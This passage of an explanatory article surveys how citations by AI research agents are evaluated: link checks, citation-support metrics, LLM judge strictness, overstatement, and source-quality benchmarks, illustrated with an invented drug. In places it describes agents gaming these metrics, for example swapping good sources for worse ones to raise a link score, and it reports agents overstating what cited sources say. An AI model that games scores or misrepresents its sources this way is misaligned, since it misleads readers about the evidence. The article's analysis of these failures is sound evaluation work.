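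The check couldn't identify every dead link. Between 10% and 20% of the final links were "unknown", mostly because sites blocked the check. In the browser test of 600 unknown links from the earlier answers, 11% were dead. If that holds here, about another 1% to 2% of the final links were dead, so the true dead-link rates were probably above the reported figures of under 1%. The check would also count an invented address as live if the site returns a 200 status for every address.

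The tool helps only if the model acts on its warnings. In an early trial, the small model GPT-5-nano called the tool but kept proposing addresses that the tool had already flagged. After up to 14 rounds, 48 hallucinated links remained, and 7.5% of the model's final links weren't live.

An agent told only to get rid of dead links might replace good sources with worse ones. If the dorvexin trial report has moved, the agent could replace it with the "10 best new migraine drugs" list, whose link works. The evidence would then be worse even though the link score had improved. When urlhealth finds an archived copy of the report, it returns the copy's address, which the agent could cite instead.

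## Measuring whether the cited page supports the claim

A link can open a real page that doesn't contain the claim. To test for this, researchers split a report into statements, fetch the pages it cites, and check whether each page supports the statement attached to it. One study can need tens of thousands of these checks, so an LLM judge usually does the checking. Published scores range from under 10% to over 90%. Some of that range comes from real differences between agents, but much of it comes from what researchers count and how strict their judges are.

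### Three ways to count support

Suppose a report on dorvexin lists three sources: the trial report (A), a pharmacy's price list (B) and the regulator's approval notice (C). It makes four statements.

| Statement | Cites | Source that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Patients on dorvexin had one fewer migraine day a month than patients on placebo | A | A |
| 2. The regulator approved dorvexin in March | B | C |
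| 3. A month's supply costs $600 | B and C | B |
| 4. Most insurers cover it | Nothing | None |

Citation accuracy is the share of citations that lead to a supporting page:

citation accuracy = supported citations ÷ all citations

Two of the report's four citations are right (A for statement 1 and B for statement 3), so its accuracy is 50%.

Thoroughness compares the supported citations with all the correct ones the agent could have made from its own sources:

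citation thoroughness = supported citations ÷ all statement–source pairs where the source supports the statement

There are three such pairs, and the report cites two of them, so its thoroughness is 2/3, or 67%.

The share of unsupported statements is the fraction that no listed source supports. Here that is only statement 4, so the share is 1/4, or 25%. Statement 2 counts as supported because the approval notice is among the listed sources, even though the statement's own citation links to a price list. Some researchers therefore prefer citation recall, the share of statements that their own citations support. Statements 2 and 4 both fail that test, so recall is 2/4.

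A high thoroughness score isn't always desirable. If five websites copy the trial's result and an agent lists all six pages but cites only the trial report, its thoroughness for that statement is one in six. Citing the five copies as well would raise the score to 100% without adding evidence.

The failure rate also depends on whether you count statements or whole answers. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) summarizes a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues in which sources failed to fully support 50% to 90% of responses from seven models. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements lacked support. If each statement independently had a 30% chance of lacking support, about 97% of ten-statement answers would contain at least one unsupported statement (1 − 0.7¹⁰).

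### From ALCE to DeepTRACE

*On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) traces citation precision and recall for individual claims to ALCE, a 2023 benchmark by Gao and colleagues. Precision is close to what later papers call accuracy. ALCE used a fixed collection of documents, so its scorers didn't encounter dead links or blocked pages. Also in 2023, Liu, Zhang and Liang studied whether readers could verify the answers of AI search engines on the open web.

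*DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) adapts this kind of check for research agents in a score called FACT. An LLM extracts each statement and its cited URL from a report, and merges statements that give the same fact from the same page. A tool fetches the page, and the LLM decides whether it supports the statement. FACT gives the citation accuracy and the average number of supported citations per report. The second number is useful because accuracy ignores uncited statements, so an agent could score well on accuracy by citing only its safest claims.

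Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, checked every statement against every listed source, which is what makes it possible to calculate thoroughness. They used 303 questions and nine systems, and needed about 80,000 decisions. Besides accuracy, thoroughness and unsupported statements, DeepTRACE has five other measures:

- whether an answer to a debate question gives only one side
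- whether a one-sided answer is also very confident
- the share of statements relevant to the question
- the share of listed sources that the answer never cites
- the share of listed sources needed to support everything that has support

The table compares the FACT and DeepTRACE results for research agents. The FACT figures are for versions from the first half of 2025, and the DeepTRACE figures are from August 27, 2025.

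| Agent | FACT accuracy | Supported citations per report (FACT) | DeepTRACE accuracy | Thoroughness | Unsupported statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 78.0% | 40.8 | 79.1% | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| Gemini | 81.4% | 111.2 | 50.3% | 27.1% | 53.6% |
| Perplexity | 90.2% | 31.3 | 58.0% | 9.1% | 97.5% |
| Grok | 83.6% | 8.2 | Not tested | | |
| You.com | Not tested | | 72.3% | 83.5% | 74.6% |
| Copilot | Not tested | | 62.1% | 13.2% | 90.2% |

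Perplexity had the best accuracy under FACT but did much worse in DeepTRACE. The questions may explain part of the difference, since more than half of DeepTRACE's were debate questions, many of them leading, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" The products may also have changed between the two studies, which used different judges.

Some of the DeepTRACE figures are hard to reconcile, so I would not rank agents by them. Perplexity's agent made about six citations per answer, so an accuracy of 58% means three or four were accurate. But if 97.5% of its relevant statements had no support, the average answer contained only about 0.2 supported relevant statements. Both figures can be right only if nearly all the accurate citations belonged to statements that the judge considered irrelevant, or if the averaging distorted the figures. Gemini's accuracy is also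 50.3% in the paper's table but 40.3% in its text.

### Working links, failed fact checks

In May 2026, Onweller and colleagues, who work at the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers, published a test of 14 language models. Each model worked as a research agent with web search, on queries from a pool of 130. A program then split the reports into sentences and matched them with citations. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the program applied it to all the uncited sentences before it. Each pair of sentence and source went through three checks:

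- **Link:** does the page load?
- **Relevance:** is the page on the same topic as the claim? An LLM judge read up to 5,000 characters of the page.
- **Fact check:** does the page support the specific facts, numbers and dates? An LLM judge failed the citation if the page contradicted the claim or left it out, or if the judge was uncertain.

| Model | Link works | Relevant | Passes fact check |
|---|---|---|---|
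| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Codex | 96.9% | 91.9% | 54.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.9% | 88.3% | 51.8% |
| Pixtral Large | 100.0% | 64.9% | 51.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
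| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.7% | 82.9% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% | 60.6% | 34.3% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

At least 94% of the links from each of the 11 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models worked, but only 39% to 77% of their citations passed the fact check, depending on the model. Some newer models scored lower than older ones. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 22.6 percentage points below Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored 11.1 points below GPT-5.2.

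The open models Pixtral Large, Llama 4 Maverick and OSS-120B often failed to produce a cited report. Pixtral produced one for 16.7% of its queries, which matches 5 out of 30 but no whole number out of 130. All the success rates in the paper fit 30 queries per model, so Pixtral's scores may come from only five reports.

The rule for matching sentences with citations could lower the scores considerably. Suppose a paragraph has four sentences and one link at the end, and the page supports only the last sentence. The program matches the link with all four sentences and counts four citations. The judge passes one, so the score is 25%. If the link were matched only with the last sentence, the score would be 100%. Neither reading is clearly wrong, because writers use a link at the end of a paragraph to cite either the whole paragraph or just the last sentence.

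Sentences with several sources raise a similar problem. "Dorvexin prevents one migraine day a month and costs $600" might cite the trial report and the price list, each of which supports half of it. A judge that checks one source at a time and must answer yes or no could reject both citations, even though together they support the whole sentence.

### Does more searching make citations worse?

Onweller and colleagues also gave two models different limits on the number of tool calls. The table shows the share of citations that passed the fact check.

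| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

GPT-5.4's score fell by 62 percentage points and Opus 4.6's by 22. Onweller and colleagues describe the average as a drop of about 42%, but it is a drop of about 42 percentage points. GPT-5.4 lost 79% of its starting score and Opus 4.6 lost 28%. Scores for links and relevance stayed above 92% for both models. Onweller and colleagues conclude that too much information makes it harder for a model to stay factually accurate.

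The decline seems believable, since both scores fell at most steps, but its size is much less certain. Most of GPT-5.4's drop came between 2 and 10 tool calls and between 100 and 150, with a loss of less than nine points between 10 and 100. The paper doesn't give the number of citations at each limit, and an agent with two tool calls can't gather many sources. If the 78.6% were 11 of 14 citations, for example, the true rate could be anywhere from about 50% to 95%.

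The way the test counts citations could also explain part of the decline. Longer searches may lead to longer passages with one link at the end, or to more sentences that combine several sources, and both tend to lower the score. Agents that search longer may also find longer documents, and the judge may have seen only the start of them. The paper mentions the 5,000-character limit only for the relevance check, but if it also applied to the fact check, the judge would have missed anything later in the page, which in a long trial report could include the results.

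Even if the decline is real, a longer search may leave the reader with more supported claims. An agent that makes 10 citations at 80% accuracy has 8 accurate ones, while an agent that makes 100 at 58% has 58. The second agent also has 42 inaccurate citations, so which report is better depends on whether anyone will check it.

### How strict are the judges?

Two months later, the same group tested the judges themselves in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026). They built a long report on 25 topics, from calculus to beekeeping, and planted errors in about 60% of its claims. For example, one claim called a Taylor series a finite sum, while the cited textbook page defined it as an infinite one. Six LLMs labeled 624 pairs of claims and citations, and a human reviewed every label and settled the disagreements. Eight LLM judges then scored the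 same pairs.

The judges rejected about 86% of the subtlest planted errors and nearly all of the negated claims. But they also rejected good citations, at rates ranging from 18.3% for GPT-5.4-mini to 47.0% for GPT-OSS-120B. More expensive judges weren't reliably better.

This matters for every score in this field. If a judge rejects a share *r* of supported citations and accepts a share *w* of unsupported ones, then

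measured accuracy = true accuracy × (1 − *r*) + (1 − true accuracy) × *w*

With *r* at 20% and *w* at 5%, a true accuracy of 70% would be measured as 57.5%, close to what several models scored in the test of 14. The judge in that test can't have been as strict as GPT-OSS-120B on every report, because it passed 76.8% of Opus 4.5's citations. Still, the true rates could well be somewhat higher than the published ones.

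A judge that is equally strict at every search depth can't explain the decline seen as tool calls increase. With the same error rates, it would make a true drop of 20 points look like 15. A judge could create a false decline only if it became stricter as the claims or pages became more complicated. Leung and colleagues' results can't settle whether this happens, because they come from one artificial report in which only 18.4% of the citations were good.

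Other studies have checked their judges less thoroughly. Onweller and colleagues adjusted theirs after manually reviewing 50 to 100 decisions, but they don't report how often it agreed with the reviewers. DeepTRACE's judge correlated only moderately with human labels (0.62 on 100 decisions). Du and colleagues recruited more than 70 people to validate their benchmark, but those people rated report quality and didn't test FACT.

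A judge would be more informative if it could give more than two verdicts. The judge prompt in *CompareDR* (2026) includes separate verdicts for partial support, contradiction and insufficient material, and it doesn't treat a failed download as a contradiction. It also lets several sources support a claim together. Separate verdicts would show whether a low score came from false claims, partly supported claims or pages the checker couldn't read, though the judge would still make mistakes.

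### Where the errors enter

A score for the finished report doesn't show which part of the agent made the mistake. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced errors through three open research systems, using 20 questions from DeepResearch Bench. All three systems have a lead agent that writes or assembles the report from other agents' notes. The researchers sorted mistakes into four types:

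- **Hallucination:** the agent's notes don't support the sentence.
- **Reliance on uncited input:** the notes contain the fact but no source for it.
- **Uncited output:** the notes contain the fact and its source, but the agent leaves out the citation.
- **Insufficient citations:** the agent keeps some of the necessary sources and drops others.

| System | Citation recall | Errors traced to the lead agent | Hallucinations as a share of errors |
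|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | 58.7% | 84.7% | About 31% |
| MS-Agent | 28.5% | 52.6% | About 11% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | 100% | 95% |

A low score can therefore reflect different faults. MS-Agent's lead agent mostly mishandled citations, and its reports sometimes cited the system's internal notes instead of web pages. TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model, often attached an invented statistic to a real source. Readers would probably find invented statistics far more serious, because a missing link doesn't make a fact wrong.

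The lead agent is assigned a large share of the errors partly because of how the method traces them. The tracing starts at the finished report, works backward and stops at the first mistake it finds. If a subagent drops the placebo group from its notes on dorvexin and the lead agent then drops the citation, the method counts only the lead agent's mistake. In a separate test of individual agents, AI-Q's researcher subagents made mistakes in 70.8% of sampled sentences, compared with 30.9% for the lead agent. Passages copied from a single page were wrong or misleading only 3.8% of the time.

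That result suggested giving AI-Q's lead agent the copied passages instead of the subagents' notes. With this change, citation recall on 50 questions rose from 64.5% to 69.7% and precision from 87.6% to 94.1%, while report quality barely changed. An instruction not to use uncited information had a similar effect on recall. The recall gains are modest compared with their standard errors of three to four points, so they need a larger test. The judge that produced these figures agreed with human labels on 76% of 50 sentences.

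### Newer models and overstated claims

*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) provides the newest evidence, covering models released since mid-2026. It measures overstatement (conclusions stronger or broader than the cited documents justify), not citation accuracy.

In the earlier example of five dorvexin trials, only the first found a benefit of a full day a month. An agent could write "dorvexin prevents a migraine day a month" and cite all five. The first trial supports the sentence, so a checker looking for one supporting page would pass it. Singha Roy and colleagues instead had one LLM agent collect evidence for each conclusion and another collect evidence that contradicted or limited it. A judge then scored the conclusion from 1 (no overstatement) to 5. The table gives the results for the largest of their four question sets.

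| System | Materially overstated (3 or more) | Severely overstated (4 or more) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.4% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 28.9% | 3.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 51.5% | 3.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.5% | 6.2% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93.4% | 35.3% |

These shares may be too high. A human who scored a sample of the conclusions agreed with only 62% of the judge's scores of 3 or more. Two humans gave exactly the same score 58% of the time, so the boundary between a fair summary and an overstatement is partly subjective.

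Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited, and Sonnet 5 opened 2%. Luna otherwise worked from search extracts with a median length of 585 characters. When the researchers gave both models the full text of the cited documents and told them to match their claims to the evidence, the share of materially overstated claims fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. Giving the models only the documents or only the instructions helped much less. Agents apparently need both to see the qualifications in a source and to have a reason to mention them.

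### Supported claims from poor sources

An agent that cites the forum thread for the claim about three migraine days would pass all of these checks. FACT would count the citation as supported, and DeepTRACE would count it as accurate. If the thread were the only source, the test for overstatement would also find no problem, because it compares the claim with the cited documents and not with the trial report that the agent never found.

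If the agent cited the trial report instead, the citation would fail. The best fix is to correct the claim, but citing the thread again would raise the agent's score just as much. A report built entirely on forum posts can therefore have a citation accuracy of 100%.

*DRACO* (2026), a benchmark from Perplexity, comes closer to judging the source itself. Experts wrote an average of 39 grading criteria for each of 100 tasks, about five of which concern citations to primary documents. Perplexity's own agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, scored highest on these criteria at 64.6%. Opus 4.6 with ordinary search tools scored 56.2%, Gemini's agent 51.5% and OpenAI's o3 agent 45.8%.

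Perplexity had an interest in the result and drew the tasks from its own users' requests. But it chose requests from users who had seemed unhappy with its answers, and sent tasks back for revision if its agent scored above 90%. Its agent also ranked first overall with each of three LLM judges, though its score ranged from 50.4% to 75.5% depending on the judge.

DRACO's grading process has no step where the judge opens the cited pages. An agent could therefore earn credit for citing the dorvexin trial report even if the report didn't support the agent's claim. The agent might lose points for accuracy, but only if one of the experts' criteria covered that claim.

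## Measuring whether the right source was chosen

A citation can link to a page that supports the claim and still be a poor choice of source. In *Real-World Evaluation of an AI Agent Drafting Translational Impact Summaries* (2026), two reviewers checked 507 findings that an agent had drafted about the impact of scholars' work, and 93 were rejected by at least one of them. The most common reason was a weak source (33 findings), such as a page from a directory of healthcare providers in place of a proper profile. Eight findings had no source, and only four had a broken or mismatched link. These figures come from one agent doing one kind of task.

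Source choice is also harder to test automatically. Researchers have graded pages, checked websites against lists and sorted publishers into types. These methods can identify content farms, but they rarely show whether the agent cited the page where the information came from.

### SourceBench

Jin and colleagues released SourceBench in February 2026 to grade the pages that AI systems cite. They put 100 queries to 12 systems and scored 3,996 sources. The queries came in equal numbers from five existing datasets, which cover shopping, facts that take several steps to find, claims to check, debates, and questions from Quora. The systems were eight search-augmented models, ordinary Google search, and three search tools built for AI developers (Exa, Tavily and Gensee). The test didn't include research agents' long reports, though the same method would work on them.

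An LLM judge gives each page eight scores from 1 to 5. The three scores for content count one and a half times as much as the others:

total = 100 × (1.5 × (relevance + accuracy + neutrality) + freshness + owner + author + domain + layout) ÷ 47.5

The highest possible sum is 47.5, so a page with eight fives gets 100. The scale runs from 20 to 100 because a page with eight ones gets 20. The table shows ten of the systems.

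| System | Total | Relevance | Domain | Sources also in Google's first five pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.1 | 3.92 | 4.74 | 16.0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83.4 | 4.33 | 4.33 | 29.7% |
| Gensee | 81.8 | 4.44 | 4.10 | 28.4% |
| GPT-4o | 81.5 | 4.24 | 4.18 | 27.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.3 | 4.21 | 4.08 | 37.1% |
| Google search, top five results | 79.9 | 3.95 | 4.23 | |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 79.4 | 3.63 | 3.99 | 21.0% |
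| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.0 | 3.63 | 3.96 | 23.5% |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 78.5 | 3.69 | 4.18 | 40.0% |
| Tavily | 78.3 | 3.55 | 4.16 | 55.5% |

GPT-5 has a clear lead, while the other 11 systems are all within about five points of one another. GPT-5's sources were slightly less relevant than Google's top results but scored higher on everything else, which put it nine points ahead of Google. A little over half of those nine points come from the five scores that don't concern content.

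Google's first five pages of results included 16% of GPT-5's sources, compared with 55% of those from Tavily, which ranked last. Jin and colleagues conclude that AI search finds good sources that ordinary search ranks low. The results for GPT-5 and Tavily fit that explanation, but the two Gemini 3 models had the next-lowest overlap with Google's results and still scored slightly below Google. Looking beyond Google's first pages evidently isn't enough to find better sources.

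### A summary that outscores the original

Suppose someone asks whether dorvexin is worth its price, and the judge grades three pages. The scores below are invented, but the standards for a score of 5 come from SourceBench.

| Score | What earns a 5 | Forum thread | Trial report | Polished summary on a health site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Answers the query completely | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Accuracy | Claims backed by primary sources | 3 | 5 | 4 |
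| Neutrality | Neutral tone and several viewpoints | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Freshness | Dated or updated within about a year | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Owner | Clear leadership, funding and contact details | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Author | A named expert with credentials that readers can check | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Domain | A government, university, major news outlet or established brand | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Layout | No intrusive advertisements | 4 | 4 | 5 |
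| **Total** | | **68.4** | **87.4** | **96.8** |

The trial report's content scores add up to 13 and its other scores to 22, so its total is 100 × (19.5 + 22) ÷ 47.5 = 87.4. The summary scores more than nine points higher, which is about as large as GPT-5's lead over Google.

The trial report loses points for relevance because it doesn't include the price, and for freshness because journals rarely update published trials. Neither makes it worse evidence of what the drug does. The summary could leave out the placebo group and still seem accurate and well maintained.

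None of the eight scores measures whether a page is the original source. The accuracy score comes closest, because it rewards pages that cite primary sources. But that could help the summary more than the trial report. If the health site added a link to the trial, its accuracy score might rise to 5 and its total to a perfect 100.

The judge also grades each page against the user's query without seeing the sentence that cites it. The forum thread therefore scores 68.4 whether the agent cites it for patients' nausea or for the drug's average effect. Catching a page that doesn't support the claim it is cited for would require a separate check of citation accuracy.

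Some of the grading rules are crude. Under the judge's instructions, every .gov and .edu page scores 5 for domain, which would include a student's homework on a university server. The owner, author and domain scores also tend to rise together, so a famous institution can get credit for its reputation three times.

### How far to trust the SourceBench scores

Two graduate students graded 45 pages by hand. Jin and colleagues used these pages to choose examples for the judge's prompts, and then measured the judge's error on the same 45. The judge's error on other pages is probably larger.

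Even on those pages, the judge was less accurate than the paper's text suggests. According to the text, the average error is within 0.5 points for every score, but in the paper's table it is 0.54 for owner, 0.56 for relevance and 0.91 for freshness. The freshness error is large for a scale from 1 to 5. The error for the average of all eight scores is only 0.20, presumably because mistakes in different directions cancel out.

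Random mistakes by the judge don't matter much for the ranking, because each system has more than 300 sources on average. A consistent bias would matter more. If the judge overrates slick corporate pages, for example, systems that cite many of them will rank too high.

There is also a conflict of interest, because one author, Yiying Zhang, is affiliated with GenseeAI, whose search tool ranked third. I see no sign that this affected the grading, but the tool's rank depends on how the scores are weighted. If all eight scores count equally, Gensee drops to fifth, behind GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, though the three are almost tied. Jin and colleagues keep some queries out of their public code release and use them for official scoring, which makes it harder for companies to tune a product to the test.

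A smaller experiment in the paper has a more serious problem. The researchers connected two DeepSeek models, a plain one and one that reasons step by step, to either Tavily or Gensee. They report that the plain model with Gensee scored highest, and conclude that good search can replace reasoning and even outperform it. But their published totals match their formula only if the domain score is left out, and the last column adds it back.

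| Setup | Published total | Recalculated total |
|---|---|---|
| Plain model with Gensee | 76.0 | 85.4 |
| Reasoning model with Tavily | 75.8 | 85.6 |
| Reasoning model with Gensee | 74.1 | 83.4 |
| Plain model with Tavily | 70.1 | 79.0 |

The plain model goes from 0.2 points ahead to 0.2 points behind. Both differences are too small to mean anything, especially since the average scores appear to come from only about 60 to 80 pages per setup. The scores still support a more modest conclusion, which is that switching the plain model from Tavily to Gensee added about six points, roughly as much as keeping Tavily and switching to the reasoning model. Making both changes didn't help further.

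### Rating the website instead of the page

Looking up a website on a list takes much less work than having a judge read every page. For questions about politicians, Grossman and colleagues used ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, which covered about half of the sources. Low-credibility sources made up only 0.6% of the rated sources for Gemini, 0.5% for AI Overviews and 0.2% for ordinary search. Nearly all of the "medium or low" sources they found were therefore medium, which makes the gap between Gemini and ordinary search less alarming.

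Coverage is likely to be worse outside politics, since a list of news outlets won't include a pharmacy's price list or most medical journals. Wikipedia's editors keep a broader list, Perennial Sources, of outlets whose reliability they have discussed repeatedly. But *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (2025) cites a study in which only 23% of English Wikipedia articles cited any source on that list.

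Popularity rankings cover far more websites. Grossman and colleagues used the Tranco ranking and found that the 1,000 most popular sites supplied 37.8% of the sources in ordinary search, 36.5% in AI Overviews and 27.9% in Gemini. The gap was wider for the first source listed, where the shares were 52.7%, 40.0% and 32.6%. But popularity is weak evidence of quality, since Facebook is far more popular than the website of a small country's drug regulator.

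Rating a whole website misses good pages on weak sites and bad pages on strong ones. If a statistician finds a mistake in the dorvexin trial and explains it on a personal blog, the post gets the blog's low rating, while a newspaper's careless rewrite of the manufacturer's press release gets the newspaper's high rating.

Different tests can also rank the same companies in opposite orders. In *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues checked the sources that four assistants used for 100 claims on topics prone to misinformation. Perplexity's sources were the most credible, ahead of GPT-5's. In SourceBench, GPT-5 came first and Perplexity's model tenth. The questions and product versions differed, so both results may be right, but neither shows which company's AI cites better sources in general.

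### Sorting sources by publisher

A third method is to classify sources by who published them. In *Authority Signals in AI Cited Health Sources*, Jacques, Datuowei and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.2 Pro 100 common health questions in January 2026 and requested links each time. They classified the 615 sources it cited into eight kinds of publisher and recorded details such as authorship, references and dates.

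| Publisher | Share of sources |
|---|---|
| Medical institutions | 30.6% |
| Government | 19.3% |
| Commercial health sites | 12.4% |
| Professional and practice websites | 11.9% |
| Encyclopedias | 10.7% |
| Professional associations | 8.6% |
| Peer-reviewed journals | 5.7% |
| News and media | 0.8% |

Jacques and colleagues describe 75.7% of the sources as institutional, meaning everything except commercial sites and practice websites. This category includes Wikipedia, which accounts for 10.7% of all sources. Without Wikipedia, the institutional share is 65.0%.

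These figures are fairly reassuring about ChatGPT's use of dubious health sites, but they show little about how often it cites original studies. Only 5.7% of citations went to journals, where most original medical studies appear, and a hospital's page for patients usually explains research that someone else did.

The details the researchers recorded often conflict. Only 13.3% of the medical institutions' pages listed references, while all of the encyclopedia pages did. Dates from 2024 or later appeared on 61.6% of the practice websites, compared with 2.9% of the journal sources, so a score that rewards recency could favor a clinic's marketing page over the study it describes. Of all the sources, 64.7% had no named author, so requiring one would exclude most of what ChatGPT cited, both good and bad.

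Some benchmarks rank publishers in tiers. *ICBCBench* (2026), a test of financial research, has four tiers and gives older sources lower scores. Its top tier includes official institutions and leading financial outlets, so a central bank's announcement and a newspaper story about it can get the same score for authority. *DeepWeb-Bench* (2026) also uses four tiers, based on where a source comes from, and acknowledges that these tiers favor places where the law requires companies to publish information. An agent researching a private firm elsewhere could score badly because no official filing exists.

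### Matching the source to the subject

Seo and colleagues object that SourceBench and similar methods treat quality as a fixed property of a page, although the same page can suit one question and not another. They instead use a grid of ten subjects and six types of source, in which a personal blog can be acceptable for a question about cooking but not for one about medicine. Specialists in each subject rated the grid independently and largely agreed with it.

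The researchers applied the grid to 761,495 citations that ten search-augmented models gave when answering 11,200 questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They judged 27.1% unsuitable. For most of the models, the rate was nearly twice as high on high-stakes subjects, such as health and money, as on others.

The models that chose the most suitable sources did not represent them the most accurately. Only 8.0% of GPT-5's citations went to unsuitable sources, but an LLM judge found that 42.3% of its citations misrepresented the cited page. Claude Haiku cited unsuitable sources more often (30.1%) but misrepresented pages less often (12.3%). Which of the two models ranks higher therefore depends on whether the evaluation measures source choice or citation support.

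Differences between the five companies accounted for 96% of the variation in suitability, and models from the same company had similar scores. Seo and colleagues take this as evidence that the search system, more than the model, determines which sources appear. That is plausible, but a company's models also share much of their training. Unsuitable sources were more common in answers with more than 20 citations (31.7%) than in those with five or fewer (22.4%). This might be a concern for research agents, which cite many sources, but the answers came from different models and questions.

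The grid improves on a fixed score, but it scores a source by the subject of the question, not by the claim the source is cited for. On a medical question, a forum thread gets the same low score for "some patients felt sick" as for "the drug prevents three migraine days". A government health page gets the same high score whether it announces a decision or summarizes someone else's study.

### Three counts for the missing information

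Three simple counts would measure what these methods leave out:

- **Use of originals:** claims that cite their original source ÷ claims whose original source is available.
- **Reliance on user posts:** claims whose evidence all goes back to user-generated content ÷ all claims with citations.
- **Independent origins:** the number of separate studies, records or witnesses behind a claim, with copies counted once.

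A systematic review counts as the original source for an average it calculated. The second count traces a Wikipedia article with a footnote to the source in the footnote, so the article counts as a user post only if the trail ends at one. An invented report on dorvexin shows how the counts work.

| Claim | Cited pages | Cites the original? | Only user posts? | Independent origins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
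| In the first trial, patients on dorvexin had one fewer migraine day than patients on placebo | The "10 best" list | No | No | 1 |
| The regulator approved dorvexin in March | The regulator's notice | Yes | No | 1 |
| Across five trials, the average benefit was half a day | A systematic review | Yes | No | 5 |
| The pharmacy charges $600 for a month's supply | The pharmacy's price list | Yes | No | 1 |
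| Some patients write that the nausea faded | Two threads by different patients | Yes | Yes | 2 |
| Dorvexin stops working after a year | Three health sites that repeat one forum post | No | Yes | 1 |

The report cites the original source for four of six claims (67%), and two (33%) rest only on user posts. The most worrying claim is that dorvexin stops working after a year. It has three citations, none to a forum, so counting the cited websites would not reveal the problem. A reader would have to trace the citations to discover that all the evidence is one person's post.

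A low count isn't always a fault. The claim about nausea rests on user posts because patients are the right people to ask, and one origin is enough for the approval date because the notice is the decision itself. The counts are most useful for finding claims that need a closer look. Adding them into a single score would hide the same things that SourceBench's total hides.

Jiao and colleagues suggest several clues for tracing where information originated. Links and quotations can show that one page used another, dates show which came first, and similar wording may reveal copying when there is no link. Any of these clues can be missing or wrong.

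Language models could do some of the tracing. Jiao and colleagues also asked models to identify the origins behind 200 of their sets of invented pages. GPT-5.5 and o3 got every set right and Claude Opus 4.8 got 188, but Claude Haiku 4.5 got only 105 and GPT-4o-mini got none.

A researcher could trace a random sample of 100 claims instead of every claim. This would estimate either of the two shares to within about 10 percentage points, enough to distinguish an agent that usually cites originals from one that rarely does.

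### What existing benchmarks count

None of the benchmarks covered here reports all three counts, though several measure something close to the first. Azime and colleagues' rating sheet covers whether sources are authoritative but not whether they are originals. DRACO's judge gives credit for citing primary documents but doesn't open them.

Mochizuki, Komatsu and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Citation Vulnerabilities in Generative Engines*, counted citations to primary sources in 4,200 answers from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash to 280 questions about politics. They treated a page as a primary source if its domain was on a list of party websites. Primary sources received 60% to 65% of citations in Japan but only 25% to 45% in the United States. This definition makes counting easy, but a party's website is a primary source only for what the party says and does, not for whether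 its tax cut worked.

In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,100 questions over two weeks in February 2026, based on the same day's BBC stories, and checked whether chatbots cited the BBC. The rate was 28.5% for Grok 4, 0.2% for GPT-5 and zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Yet Claude answered 90.4% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, so a test of answers alone would not have shown the difference in sources.

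The low rates don't prove that GPT-5 and Claude chose badly. The BBC restricts some AI crawlers, and other outlets may have covered the same events firsthand. The BBC story itself may not be the original, for example when it quotes a government statement. A fair count would separate originals that the agent could open from those it couldn't.

*DR³-Eval* (2026) starts with a list of the documents a report needs and measures the share of them that the agent cites. These documents can include summaries, so the score doesn't show how often an agent finds original sources. The same method would show this if the list contained only originals.

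Mochizuki and colleagues found that about 30% of citations went to pages that anyone can publish after registering, such as Reddit threads and personal blogs. This is a share of citations, so it doesn't show how many claims relied on those pages alone.

Researchers have given more attention to whether sources have independent origins. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* compares the problem to the newsroom rule of confirming a story with two sources, which counts independent sources rather than publications. *Super Research* (2026) flags reports in which one reference receives an unusually large share of the citations. This check detects heavy reliance on a single page, but not citations spread over five copies of the same study.

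DeepTRACE's measure of necessary sources has a similar limitation. If five pages all support a report's only claim, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues count one of them as necessary, for a score of 1/5, whether the pages describe five separate studies or all repeat the same one.

The test by Zhao and colleagues comes closest to the third count because it checks whether a main claim has at least two independent origins. They found no such check in the eight groups of earlier benchmarks and training methods they compared it with. Of the 256 answers from Tencent's search assistant, 85 failed because their sources shared an origin, and 27 failed because they had no valid citation or no second source.

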